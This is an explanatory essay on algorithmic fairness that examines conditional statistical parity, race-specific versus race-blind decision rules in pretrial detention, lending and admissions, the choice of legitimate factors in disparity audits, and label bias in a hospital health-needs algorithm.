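Each of these reference rates is defensible. Using Group 1's rates assumes that the rule treats Group 1 correctly and is too harsh on Group 2, while using Group 2's rates assumes that the rule is too lenient on Group 1. The pooled rate suits decisions with a fixed number of places, such as detention in a jail that is already full, because it keeps the total unchanged. Žliobaitė and colleagues consider decisions without such a limit, such as loans that are available to everyone who qualifies.

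The convention also differs between papers. The 2011 paper uses the average, while Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe the 2013 journal version as keeping the share of people detained in each stratum unchanged, which is the pooled rate. Anyone who reports that legitimate factors "explain" a certain share of a disparity should therefore say which rate they used.

The disparity that remains after accounting for the listed factors is not necessarily illegal. Some of it may reflect information that the researchers lacked, as Bhutta and colleagues concluded about the automated mortgage systems.

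*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) instead divides a gap by its causes. The direct part is the protected attribute's direct effect on the decision. The indirect part runs through things the attribute influences, as sex may influence the choice of department. The spurious part comes from background conditions associated with both the attribute and the decision. This division is closer to what people usually mean by discrimination, but it requires a causal model, while the arithmetic above requires only a list of legitimate factors.

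### Repairing the records

Žliobaitė and colleagues split the gap so that they can remove the bad part from the records before anyone trains a model on them. Their method, local massaging, handles each stratum separately. It ranks the men and the women by how likely they were to get in, then changes the recorded decisions closest to the borderline until both sexes reach the fair rate. In the example, that means marking 40 rejected women as accepted and 10 accepted men as rejected for medicine, and 10 women and 40 men for computer science. An alternative, local preferential sampling, changes who is in the data instead of changing the decisions. It deletes women who just missed out and men who just got in, and duplicates women who just got in and men who just missed out.

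Both local methods were tested on the American income data with the gap in working hours and on Dutch census records. Earlier methods, which forced equal overall rates, overcorrected and put men at a disadvantage when marital status was taken into account. The local methods brought the part of the gap that legitimate factors did not explain close to zero in most of the American tests, but did less well on the Dutch data. Accuracy fell by at most 5 per cent, but it was measured against the original, biased decisions, so some loss was intended.

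The most interesting result came from artificial data on 10,000 men and 10,000 women, with test scores spread evenly from 1 to 100. In one scenario, officers add 5 points to each man's score, take 5 from each woman's and accept anyone above 70, regardless of programme. Men therefore need more than 65 and women more than 75. A decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, was then trained on test scores and programme but not sex.

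Suppose 80 per cent of the women apply for medicine and 80 per cent of the men for computer science. Men make up one in five of the medical applicants who scored between 66 and 75, and the officers accepted only those men, so the best prediction for that band is rejection. In the same band for computer science, four in five applicants are men, so the best prediction is acceptance. The tree ends up with a cut-off of 75 for medicine and 65 for computer science.

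This tree is blind, and it satisfies conditional statistical parity with programme as the legitimate factor because it accepts 25 per cent of both sexes in medicine and 35 per cent of both in computer science. Yet it accepts 33 per cent of men and 27 per cent of women overall, and the entire 6-point gap comes from the officers' bias.

Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore set two conditions. Men and women in a stratum must get the same rate, and that rate must be the one the stratum would have had without discrimination. Conditional statistical parity, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues later defined it, requires only the first condition.

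### Does conditional parity repair blindness?

In a footnote, Corbett-Davies and colleagues named two limitations of blindness. Legitimate features correlate with race, so no rule is completely blind, and blindness need not reduce disparities. They wrote that conditional parity "mitigates these limitations."

The remark is partly right about correlated features. In the neighbourhood example, a blind rule treated Group 2 more harshly because of where its members lived, and the conditional test detected this. But the test can only detect discrimination through features that are not on the list of legitimate factors. The decision tree discriminated through programme, which was on the list, so it passed the test.

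The remark is not generally true of disparities. Equalising the strata cut one gap from 20.4 points to 13.0 but widened another from 1 point to nearly 12. Even when equalising narrows a gap, the effect may be small. In Bhutta and colleagues' mortgage data, equal rates among closely matched applicants would have removed only about 2 points of the 9-point gap between Black and white denial rates.

According to the footnote, conditional parity also keeps the "intuitive appeal" of blindness. Much of that appeal comes from race playing no part in the decision. In the neighbourhood example, a court could equalise the rates by no longer using neighbourhood, and the rule would stay blind. If the court kept neighbourhood because it helps predict crime, it would have to adjust decisions by race to equalise the rates.

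## What does it take to satisfy conditional statistical parity, and what does it cost?

A court can equalise detention rates within strata in many ways while still using neighbourhood. Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out which of these rules prevents the most violent crime, then used Broward County records to estimate how much safety a court would lose even with that rule.

### The best rule

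They measure a decision rule by its "immediate utility":

u = E[Y × D] − c × E[D]

The first term is the share of defendants whom the rule jails and who would otherwise have committed a violent crime. The second is the share it jails, multiplied by c, the cost of one detention measured in crimes prevented. If c is 0.3, jailing ten people is worthwhile only if it prevents at least three crimes. Because s is the probability that Y is 1, one can rewrite the formula as:

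u = E[D × (s − c)]

Each person in jail therefore adds their risk minus c to the total. The researchers proved what the best rule looks like under four different requirements:

| Requirement | Best rule |
|---|---|
| None | One cut-off, c, for everybody |
| Statistical parity | A cut-off for each group |
| Equal false positive rates (equal detention among people who would not commit a violent crime) | A cut-off for each group, with different values from those for statistical parity |
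| Conditional statistical parity | A cut-off for each combination of group and stratum |

With two racial groups and four levels of prior convictions, conditional statistical parity takes eight cut-offs. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The strata do not affect one another, so one can find the best rule for each stratum separately.
2. Suppose the rule must detain 20 per cent of each group in a stratum. Each person detained adds s − c, so the best choice is the riskiest 20 per cent of each group, which amounts to a cut-off for each group.
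3. If the groups' risks differ within the stratum, a cut-off that catches 20 per cent of one group catches some other share of the other group. The two cut-offs therefore have to differ.
4. It remains to choose the percentage. Raising it brings in less and less risky people, so the net benefit rises to a single peak and then falls. At the peak, the people exactly at the cut-offs have an average risk of c, when one weights each group by its size in the stratum.

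The proof assumes that risk in every stratum covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and that no group of people shares exactly the same value. Under this assumption, some cut-off always detains exactly the required share, and only one rule is best. Real scores do have ties, which the researchers broke at random in their experiment. They also treat every violent crime as equally harmful and every detention as equally costly, though they say that relaxing this hardly changes the result. Applying the rule also requires people's true risks, which a court can only estimate.

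### What race adds

A hypothetical stratum shows why the cut-offs depend on race. It contains 100 defendants from each of two groups, all with one or two prior convictions. Their risk, estimated from features other than race, ranges evenly from 0 to 40 per cent in Group 1 and from 20 to 60 per cent in Group 2. The cost c is 0.3. Each of these rules detains 100 of the 200 people:

| Rule | Group 1 detained | Group 2 detained | Expected crimes by people released | Uses race? | Equal rates? |
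|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 30% | 25 | 75 | 17.5 | No | No |
| Cut-offs at 20% for Group 1 and 40% for Group 2 | 50 | 50 | 20.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A random half of the stratum | 50 | 50 | 30.0 | No | Yes |

The race-specific cut-offs swap 25 people from Group 1, whose average risk is 25 per cent, for 25 people from Group 2, whose average risk is 35 per cent, which results in 2.5 extra crimes. The random rule results in 12.5 extra crimes because it uses only the legitimate factor and so does not distinguish between people in the stratum by risk.

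Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, warn that using only the legitimate factors may reduce predictive performance unacceptably. According to the theorem, if the rule also uses other informative features, the best way to satisfy conditional statistical parity is to apply different cut-offs by race. The best rule that satisfies this proposed repair to blindness therefore usually takes race into account.

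Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that, with race-specific cut-offs, a court may release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. Such cut-offs would probably face the strictest form of constitutional review.

Local massaging, the record-repair method from the previous section, also produces different cut-offs by group when applied to a single-cut-off rule. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that the result is not optimal. The method keeps the number of people detained in each stratum unchanged, while the best rule may detain more in one stratum and fewer in another.

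### The Broward estimate

In the experiment, the researchers fixed the share of defendants detained at 30 per cent. They could do this because they proved that choosing a cost c is equivalent to choosing how many people to detain. They used their race-free risk score throughout, and used race only to set the cut-offs. Prior convictions, in the four bins described earlier, were the only legitimate factor.

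They split the 3,377 defendants at random, used 70 per cent of them to build the score and find the best cut-offs, and tested the resulting rule on the other 30 per cent. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. They compared the rule with a single cut-off that also detains 30 per cent of defendants.

| Requirement | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
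|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | 4% | 10% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Statistical parity | 9% | 17% |

"Low risk" here means that the single cut-off would have released the person. Because the number in jail stays the same, each low-risk person who is detained replaces a riskier person who is released. Detaining 30 per cent of the 3,377 defendants means jailing about 1,013 people, and conditional parity would swap roughly 100 of them. The 4 per cent increase in violent crime is relative, so if released defendants would have committed 100 violent crimes under the single cut-off, they would commit about 104 under conditional parity.

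Conditional parity led to the smallest estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants of the three requirements, at 4 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for statistical parity. Statistical parity removes the whole 22-point gap between Black and white detention rates, but the researchers do not report how much of the gap remains under conditional parity, so it is hard to judge whether the tradeoff is worthwhile. Some gap almost certainly remains, since more Black defendants had long records.

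The cost also depends heavily on the list of legitimate factors. In Broward it is 9 per cent with an empty list, and zero if the list includes every feature in the risk score. The 4 per cent figure is for one particular list between these extremes. The researchers do not estimate the cost of detaining people on prior convictions alone, which would satisfy conditional statistical parity without using race.

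### How far to trust the figures

The most serious objection is that the researchers measured arrests for violent crime, which uneven policing can distort. In the hypothetical stratum, suppose that the records overstate the risk of everyone in Group 2 by 20 points, so that the two groups are in fact equally dangerous. Cut-offs on recorded risk of 20 per cent for Group 1 and 40 per cent for Group 2 are then the same cut-off on true risk, and moving to them would reduce crime from 12.5 to 10. In this example, equal rates improve safety if the records overstate Group 2's risk by more than 10 points, and reduce it if the overstatement is smaller.

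Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that measurement error is a smaller problem for serious crime. They cite research finding that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences is consistent with victims' reports and offenders' own accounts. If that holds in Broward County, measurement error is unlikely to explain all of the 4 per cent.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reject the idea that fairness has a cost in criminal justice. Using the COMPAS data that ProPublica published, they trained a series of models, ranging from the most accurate to one that labelled Black defendants and others high risk at almost the same rate. Compared with the most accurate model, this one was 31 per cent less accurate for Black defendants and 4.5 per cent less accurate for everyone else. They argue that this loss matters less than it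 seems because the models' accuracy measures how well they predict arrests, not crime.

They also compared both models with records of who had reoffended within two years. One type of error fell from 90 cases to 3, and the other rose from 231 to 421, but it is hard to tell which is which. They define a false negative as a reoffender labelled low risk, and report that false negatives fell. But they explain the fall by saying that low-risk people are now very unlikely to be labelled high risk, which would describe a fall in false positives. On either reading, total errors rose from 321 to 424, and the number of people labelled high risk rose or fell by 277. A model that changes this number so much is not comparable with the 2017 rules, which all detained 30 per cent.

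Their evidence therefore does not show that parity involves no tradeoff. Their argument about arrests is stronger. They write that there is no reliable data on who commits crimes, as opposed to who gets arrested. But without that data, nobody can show that there is no tradeoff either. They also tested statistical parity and equal error rates, not conditional parity.

Immediate utility leaves out later effects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that extra loans to minorities might eventually lead to a more productive distribution of wealth. They also mention a defendant who is her children's only caregiver, whose detention would do more harm than c reflects. *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) applies a richer measure to the Broward records, estimating the costs of detention to the individual and to the public separately.

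The data are also limited. Each test used about 1,000 people, divided between two races and four levels of convictions, so some of the groups must have been small. Averaging over 100 random splits makes the results depend less on any one split, but all the splits come from the same few thousand people in one Florida county. Defendants who spent most of the two years in custody are missing unless police arrested them for a violent crime in that time.

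Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in ProPublica's widely used two-year files. ProPublica applied a cut-off date to people who had not reoffended but not to people who had, so the files contain too many reoffenders. Barenstein suggests that some researchers who built their own samples may have avoided this. Corbett-Davies and colleagues built their own, but their description leaves it unclear whether they applied the same date to both groups. Too many reoffenders would raise the estimated risks, but the effect on the 4 per cent is uncertain.

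Finally, the single cut-off may not be a fair baseline. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a malicious official who wants to release every white defendant. In both racial groups, 20 per cent of defendants would reoffend. The official uses detailed records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, but ignores white defendants' records and assigns them all a risk of 20 per cent. The scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same 30 per cent cut-off, yet the court detains only Black defendants. The researchers know of no evidence that anyone has done this on purpose, but they add that careless omissions could have similar effects.

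### Training with race and deciding without it

Many organisations cannot use race when they make a decision, because the law forbids it or because they do not know the person's race. Some researchers have therefore looked for a compromise that uses race to train the model but not to make decisions with it.

Ghassemi and colleagues, most of them at J.P. Morgan's AI research group, designed such a method for conditional parity. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. They add a penalty:

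total = prediction error + λ × gap between groups within strata

A larger λ (lambda) makes the model give up more accuracy to reduce the gap. The gap measures differences between the groups' whole score distributions, not only their averages. Training a separate model for each stratum works badly when there are many strata with few people in each. The penalty avoids this by letting one model learn from everybody. In the researchers' tests on several datasets, it generally balanced accuracy and parity better than other methods.

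The finished rule is blind, but it can narrow the gap only by treating people differently according to other features correlated with race. In the hypothetical stratum, suppose that 80 per cent of Group 2 and 20 per cent of Group 1 live in a certain area, and that living there adds no information about a person's risk. A blind rule can then set one cut-off for the area and another for everywhere else.

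| Cut-off inside the area | Cut-off elsewhere | Group 1 detained | Group 2 detained | Expected crimes by people released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 25 | 75 | 17.5 |
| 40% | 20% | 40 | 60 | 20.0 |
| 45% | 15% | 50 | 50 | 22.5 |

In the middle row, the rule guesses each person's group from their address and applies the race-specific cut-offs. This leaves a 20-point gap because a fifth of the guesses are wrong. To close the gap, the rule has to push the cut-offs further apart. It then detains every member of Group 2 who lives outside the area, even at a risk of 21 per cent, but releases a member of Group 2 inside the area whose risk is 44 per cent. It also results in more crime than using race openly, at 22.5 compared with 20.

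The best blind rule for statistical parity has a known form, which Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, use to study its effects. With two groups, 1 and 2, it is:

D = 1 if s(x) > c + λ × [Pr(A = 2 | x) / Pr(A = 2) − Pr(A = 1 | x) / Pr(A = 1)]

The bracket measures how much more typical a person's features are of Group 2 than of Group 1, and λ is just large enough to close the gap. Conditional parity is parity within each stratum, so the same formula applies with a separate λ for each stratum. In the example, conditional parity lowers the expected number of crimes only slightly, from 22.5 to about 22.4. If race can be predicted perfectly from the features, the bracket takes one fixed value for each group, and the rule becomes a pair of race-specific cut-offs. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) conversely treats decisions that use race as the special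 case in which the probability of belonging to a group is always 0 or 1.

Divol and Gaucher (2026), in *Demographic Parity in Regression and Classification Within the Unawareness Framework*, proved a similar result for predictions of a quantity, such as a salary. The most accurate blind prediction that satisfies statistical parity depends only on the ordinary blind prediction for a person and an estimate of which group the person belongs to. They describe this as "indirectly implementing disparate treatment".

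Divol and Gaucher also proved that the reordering in the example is unavoidable. If the ordinary blind prediction violates parity and nobody's features reveal their group with certainty, any blind prediction that satisfies parity must rank some members of the same group in a different order than the ordinary prediction does. They conclude that highly qualified members of a protected group could lose out. A rule that uses race openly can satisfy parity and keep the order within each group.

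Exact parity may reduce accuracy more than an organisation will accept. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) derives the best prediction for any value of λ, whether or not race is available at decision time. The method adjusts an existing model's predictions without retraining it. The paper also shows that the way the gap is measured affects whose predictions change. A penalty based on the squared distance between predictions moves people's predictions part of the way towards each other. A penalty based on how many people get different predictions brings some people to full parity and leaves the rest unchanged.

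These results let a designer choose how close to parity a rule should come, but some gap can remain at any finite λ. The formulas also assume known probabilities, but a designer has to estimate them from a limited sample, so a rule that satisfies parity in the training data may not satisfy it exactly for new people. The results of Divol and Gaucher and of Generali Lince and colleagues cover only statistical parity between two groups, without conditioning on legitimate factors.

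The effect on each group is also less predictable than under race-specific cut-offs. Yang and colleagues proved that when a lender uses race openly to narrow a gap in approvals, the disadvantaged group's approval rate never falls and the advantaged group's never rises. If the lender can't use race when deciding, both rates can fall or both can rise. For example, a lender might narrow the gap by refusing borderline applicants whose files look typical of the advantaged group. Some of them belong to the disadvantaged group (Yang and colleagues call these applicants "masked"), so both groups get fewer loans, and the gap shrinks only because the advantaged group loses more.

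Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, had already argued that such methods disguise different treatment. They simulated 2,000 job applicants, among whom women had about 5 years of experience on average and men about 11. Past employers had hired on experience alone, but the data also included hair length, which was longer for women on average. A method that used sex in training but not in its decisions almost equalised men's and women's hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience and hired some long-haired men who would not have been hired on experience alone.

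The hair example is artificial, so the researchers repeated the test on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The programme had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, and the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. A model that predicted sex from the other features ranked only 59 per cent of man-woman pairs correctly. Even so, 5 of the 43 applicants whom the method newly rejected were women whose files resembled those of men. The method could raise women's admission rate to at most 77.6 per cent of men's. Separate cut-offs for men and women reached 78.3 per cent with the same accuracy, and almost 100 per cent with a loss of less than 1 per cent of accuracy.

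*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds a concern about incentives. In an admissions example of this kind, the method would favour applicants in subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalise those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. It would leave a woman applying to study machine learning worse off and reward women for staying in fields where they were already common.

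Lipton and colleagues proved that a rule trained with the protected attribute but blind to it at decision time can never be more accurate than separate cut-offs for each group, when both select the same share of each group. They also warn that designers of such blind rules benefit from adding features that predict race or sex but not the outcome, because these features help the rule adjust for group membership indirectly. Leaving the law aside, they prefer explicit separate cut-offs because policymakers can see the trade-off and ensure that no member of the disadvantaged group loses a place. But a lender that may not use race cannot apply separate cut-offs. Training with race may be one of the few ways it can narrow a gap without discarding useful information.

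## Who decides which factors are legitimate, and what can go wrong?

Race-specific cut-offs and penalties in training both require somebody to choose the legitimate factors first, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. In 2.2 million stops of pedestrians between 2008 and 2011, New York police officers frisked 44 per cent of white people, 57 per cent of Black people and 58 per cent of Hispanic people for weapons. The odds of a frisk (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) adjusted for nearly everything officers had recorded before the frisk, and the ratio fell to 1.2.

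The records alone cannot show which ratio is right. They contain the reasons officers gave, such as "furtive movements", but not whether a furtive movement is a good reason to search somebody. Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021) argue in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments* that choosing the factors is a moral problem as well as a technical one, though researchers often treat it as only technical. They ask whether two defendants are in a similar situation if only one has a juvenile record. The answer depends partly on how much one blames adults for what they did as teenagers.

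### Four tests for a factor

People who defend a factor usually argue that it predicts the outcome, is necessary for the decision, is within the person's control, or is not itself a product of discrimination. A factor often meets some of these criteria and fails others.

The prediction test excludes some factors, such as the high-school diploma that Duke Power required, which had little to do with job performance. But it allows almost any factor, because nearly every feature predicts the outcome a little. Race itself predicts diabetes, so an auditor who relied on this test alone would have to accept race as a legitimate factor.

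A stricter test is whether the decision needs the factor. The factor must serve the purpose of the decision, and no less troublesome factor would serve it about as well. American courts apply a similar test to employers, called business necessity. The result depends on how one describes the purpose. A hospital programme meant to save money needs information about which patients will be expensive, while one meant for the sickest patients needs information about who is ill.

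Whether people can control a factor matters most for punishments and rewards, since it seems unfair to jail people for something they cannot change. It is a poor test in other settings such as medicine, where doctors have to act on chronic illnesses that patients did not choose. People cannot control their age either, although it is one of the more useful predictors of violent crime.

The last test is where the factor came from. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, describe a tool that helps officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It counts earlier calls to the abuse hotline, and callers report non-white families far more often than white ones. A reported family then gets more scrutiny, which makes a further report more likely. But very little data would pass this test. Kusner and Loftus (2020),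 in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, note that biased policing and plea bargaining can both distort data on past offences. Researchers may have to choose between removing all such data and keeping data they know to be biased.

| Test | Prior convictions, for detention | Credit history, for a loan | Postcode, for car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the outcome? | Yes, at least for new arrests | Yes | Often |
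| Does the decision need it? | Probably, since little else predicts as well | Probably, since the lender wants to know who repays | Doubtful, if mileage and driving record do nearly as well |
| Does the person control it? | Partly, but police choose whom to watch | Partly, but income and family wealth matter | Barely, because rents and segregation limit the choice |
| Free of past discrimination? | Not where police watched one group more closely | Not where past discrimination kept a group poorer | Rarely in American cities |

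Postcode is the worst factor to control for. American lenders used to refuse mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Jung and colleagues point out that an audit that controlled for the borrower's neighbourhood would have found no discrimination in redlining, because lenders discriminated by neighbourhood. But postcode could be a legitimate factor for flood insurance.

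Prior convictions and credit history do well on the first two tests but badly on the last two. People will accept or reject them depending on whether they care more about accurate decisions or about stopping past injustice from being passed on. More data will not resolve that disagreement, but it can show how much accuracy a court or lender would lose by dropping either factor.

In practice, whoever runs the audit often decides which factors are legitimate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues chose prior convictions themselves for Broward County, and lenders keep their own lists of acceptable variables. A firm that picks the factors for an audit of its own decisions has an incentive to choose many. Kusner and Loftus would like a rotating panel of people from different fields, including people the decisions affect, to investigate such systems.

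### Controlling for too much, or too little

The Yale legal scholar Ian Ayres coined the term "included-variable bias" for the mistake of controlling for an illegitimate factor. The supplement to a later version of the frisk paper, *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, illustrates it with a simplified version of the Duke Power case. Half the employees are Black and half are white, and both groups have the same range of experience. The company promotes only people with a diploma, and their chance of promotion rises with experience from 0 to 100 per cent.

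Suppose that 70 per cent of white employees and 30 per cent of Black employees have a diploma, and that the company promotes half of those with a diploma and nobody without one. It then promotes 35 per cent of white employees and 15 per cent of Black employees. An auditor who compares people with the same experience finds this 20-point gap, but one who also compares only people with the same diploma status finds no gap, and so misses the unjustified requirement that the Supreme Court struck down.

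Omitted-variable bias is the opposite mistake. Suppose a bank approves 90 per cent of applicants who have always paid their debts on time and 30 per cent of those who have missed payments, whatever their race. All applicants have the same income, but 80 per cent of white applicants have always paid on time, compared with 60 per cent of Black applicants. The bank approves 78 per cent of white applicants and 66 per cent of Black applicants. An auditor who has incomes but no payment records will find a 12-point gap between applicants with the same income, and may wrongly conclude that the bank treats them differently because of race.

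In both examples, adding one variable makes the gap disappear. The bank's auditor should add missed payments because they help predict whether a person will repay a loan, but Duke Power's auditor should not add the diploma because it did little to predict whether a person could do the job.

The choice of which factors to control for can decide a lawsuit. The Harvard Law Record's *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats* reports that when Ayres dropped disputed variables from one analysis, the estimated effect of being Hispanic rose by more than 400 per cent. Its t-statistic rose from 1.54 to 7.62, and researchers usually want at least 2 before they treat an effect as unlikely to be due to chance.

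Real factors are rarely as clear-cut as these. A diploma probably predicts job performance slightly, so including it at full weight is a much larger mistake than leaving it out. As a compromise, Ayres proposed including such a variable but capping its weight at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues consider the idea sound but think it is hard to work out and defend a cap for each variable.

### Controlling for risk instead of a list

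One way to avoid drawing up a list of legitimate factors is to look at how decisions turn out. The economist Gary Becker argued that if a bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard, those it accepts will repay more often than the white applicants it accepts. Jung and colleagues show how this test can fail. Suppose white applicants have either a 95 or a 50 per cent chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99 or a 50 per cent chance. A bank that lends to everyone above 90 per cent applies the same standard to all, but its Black borrowers repay 99 per cent of the time and its white borrowers 95, so Becker's test would wrongly indicate discrimination.

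Their own method, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's risk from everything available, including race.
2. Compare the decisions for people of different races with the same estimated risk.
3. Check how wrong the risk estimates would have to be to change the result.

For the second step they fit this equation, in which r is the estimated risk and D is 1 for a frisk:

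ln [Pr(D = 1) / Pr(D = 0)] = g(r) + θ

The function g describes how the log odds of being frisked change with risk. The number θ is zero for white people, and for another group it is how much higher the log odds are for its members than for white people at the same risk. A θ of 0.69 means their odds of being frisked are about twice as high.

This is very close to conditional statistical parity with risk as the only legitimate factor. Each feature counts only as much as it helps predict the outcome, so a diploma that predicts a little gets a little weight and nobody has to choose a cap. The method includes race in the first step because, as with diabetes, a race-blind estimate could assign the same risk to people whose true risks differ.

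A blind rule can fail this test. Jung and colleagues created artificial stops in which race played no part in the decision to frisk. At equal risk, the odds of being frisked were still 1.6 times as high for Black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people as for white people. The usual regression on all the recorded features showed almost no difference.

For the real data, the risk estimate came from frisks in 2008 and 2009 and was applied to about 1.2 million stops in 2010 and 2011. The estimated chance of carrying a weapon averaged 2.7 per cent for the white people stopped, 1.5 per cent for Black people and 1.7 per cent for Hispanic people. At equal risk, Black and Hispanic people had about twice the odds of being frisked as white people. This ratio is larger than the raw ratio of 1.7 because the white people stopped were more likely to have a weapon. It is much larger than the 1.2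 from the usual regression because that regression controlled for furtive movements, which correlated with race but barely predicted weapons.

When the researchers also compared people in the same precinct and type of location, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic people and stayed at 2.0 for Black people.

The researchers know whether a person had a weapon only if an officer frisked that person, so they have to make the strong assumption that people who were not frisked carried weapons as often as similar people who were. This could be wrong if officers acted on something that no form records, such as an odd answer to a question. The researchers tested this by supposing that such a clue tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and the disparities remained. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, a later version of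 the paper, replaces this clue with a single number, the average error in the risk estimates, which is easier to argue about.

They also assume that only risk matters. If finding a weapon near a school matters more than finding one elsewhere, officers could reasonably frisk people near schools who are less likely to be carrying one. Closeness to a school can be added as a factor, but that brings back the list of legitimate factors and the danger of included-variable bias.

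A single ratio can also hide differences by risk level. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but the reverse was true for high-risk people. Which group they treated more harshly overall depends on how one averages across risk levels.

Finally, the risk estimate has to be based on the right recorded outcome. Jung and colleagues chose frisks because they have a clear purpose and an easily checked result, since the officer either finds a weapon or doesn't. Few decisions have both, and a risk estimate based on the wrong outcome can make a biased system look fair.

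### The health-needs algorithm

That happened with software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that these systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. Because the extra care is expensive, the software is used to find the patients with the greatest needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015.

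The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The score looked fair when the researchers checked it against the outcome it was designed to predict, the cost of a patient's care in the following year. It was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and white patients' care $4,995, and in the top 5 per cent of scores, $35,541 and $34,059.

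The score was badly calibrated for illness. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while white patients with the same score had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function than white patients with the same score, so the way doctors counted diagnoses doesn't fully explain the difference.

This happened because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of these patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty can still make it hard to get to a clinic or take time off work, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or be treated differently by them. An accurate forecast of cost would therefore understate Black patients' needs.

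This is label bias, an error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. The usual audits would not have caught it. The software did not use race, and because the hospital treated everyone above the cut-off alike, a comparison of patients with the same predicted cost would have shown no racial gap in treatment. A risk-adjusted regression would also have shown none if the auditor had accepted cost as the measure of risk.

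To see how many Black patients the score had displaced, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients selected automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This estimate relies on hindsight, because the swaps used race and the patients' actual illnesses, and those illnesses aren't known when a forecast is made.

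A second experiment is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. The researchers trained new models on the same kind of data, all without race, and changed only the outcome the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top 3 per cent when the model predicted cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions. The drawback, if one cares about spending, is that the patients selected by illness accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs instead of 16.5 per cent.

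Doctors' judgement made little difference to the share of Black patients in the programme. Of the patients who joined, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same score, the share would have been 18.3 per cent, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the share would have been 26.9 per cent.

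The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the two sides then worked together on a new outcome that combined predicted cost with predicted illness, which cut the bias by 86 per cent on one measure. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives the reduction as 84 per cent. The reduction did not require adding race to the inputs.

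The manufacturer's mistake was to treat cost and need as the same thing, though its original choice of cost was understandable. Cost is easy to measure, one aim of the programme was to save money, and an actuaries' review judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost.

### Allowing some paths and blocking others

A list of legitimate factors can only include or exclude a factor as a whole. A causal approach can treat part of a factor's association with race as acceptable and part as unacceptable, depending on how the association arose. It starts with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, for example from race to police attention, from police attention to convictions, and from convictions to detention. Someone then decides which paths from race to the decision are acceptable.

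Suppose members of Group 2 have one more conviction on average than members of Group 1, and a risk tool adds 6 points for each conviction. The tool then scores Group 2 an average of 6 points higher. If closer policing accounts for 40 per cent of the extra convictions, a path-specific fairness rule could remove the 2.4 points that result from policing and allow the other 3.6. Ordinary conditional statistical parity, with convictions as the legitimate factor, would allow all 6 points.

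A stricter version, counterfactual fairness, blocks every route. Kusner and Loftus illustrate it with visas. In their diagram, an applicant's country of origin affects their religion, and country, religion and type of work all affect whether they get a visa. Counterfactual fairness requires that the algorithm would have made the same decision if the applicant had belonged to a different religion. An algorithm that considers only type of work meets this requirement.

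It does so only because the diagram has no arrow from religion to work. If employers in the applicant's country reserve some jobs for one religion, the diagram needs that arrow and the algorithm fails. Data on applicants often can't show which diagram is right, because several can fit the data equally well. Kusner and Loftus acknowledge this and say researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge. The policing example has the same weakness. Another researcher might put the share due to policing at 70 per cent and allow only 1.8 points. Nobody records the crimes that police never discover, so neither researcher can prove the other wrong.

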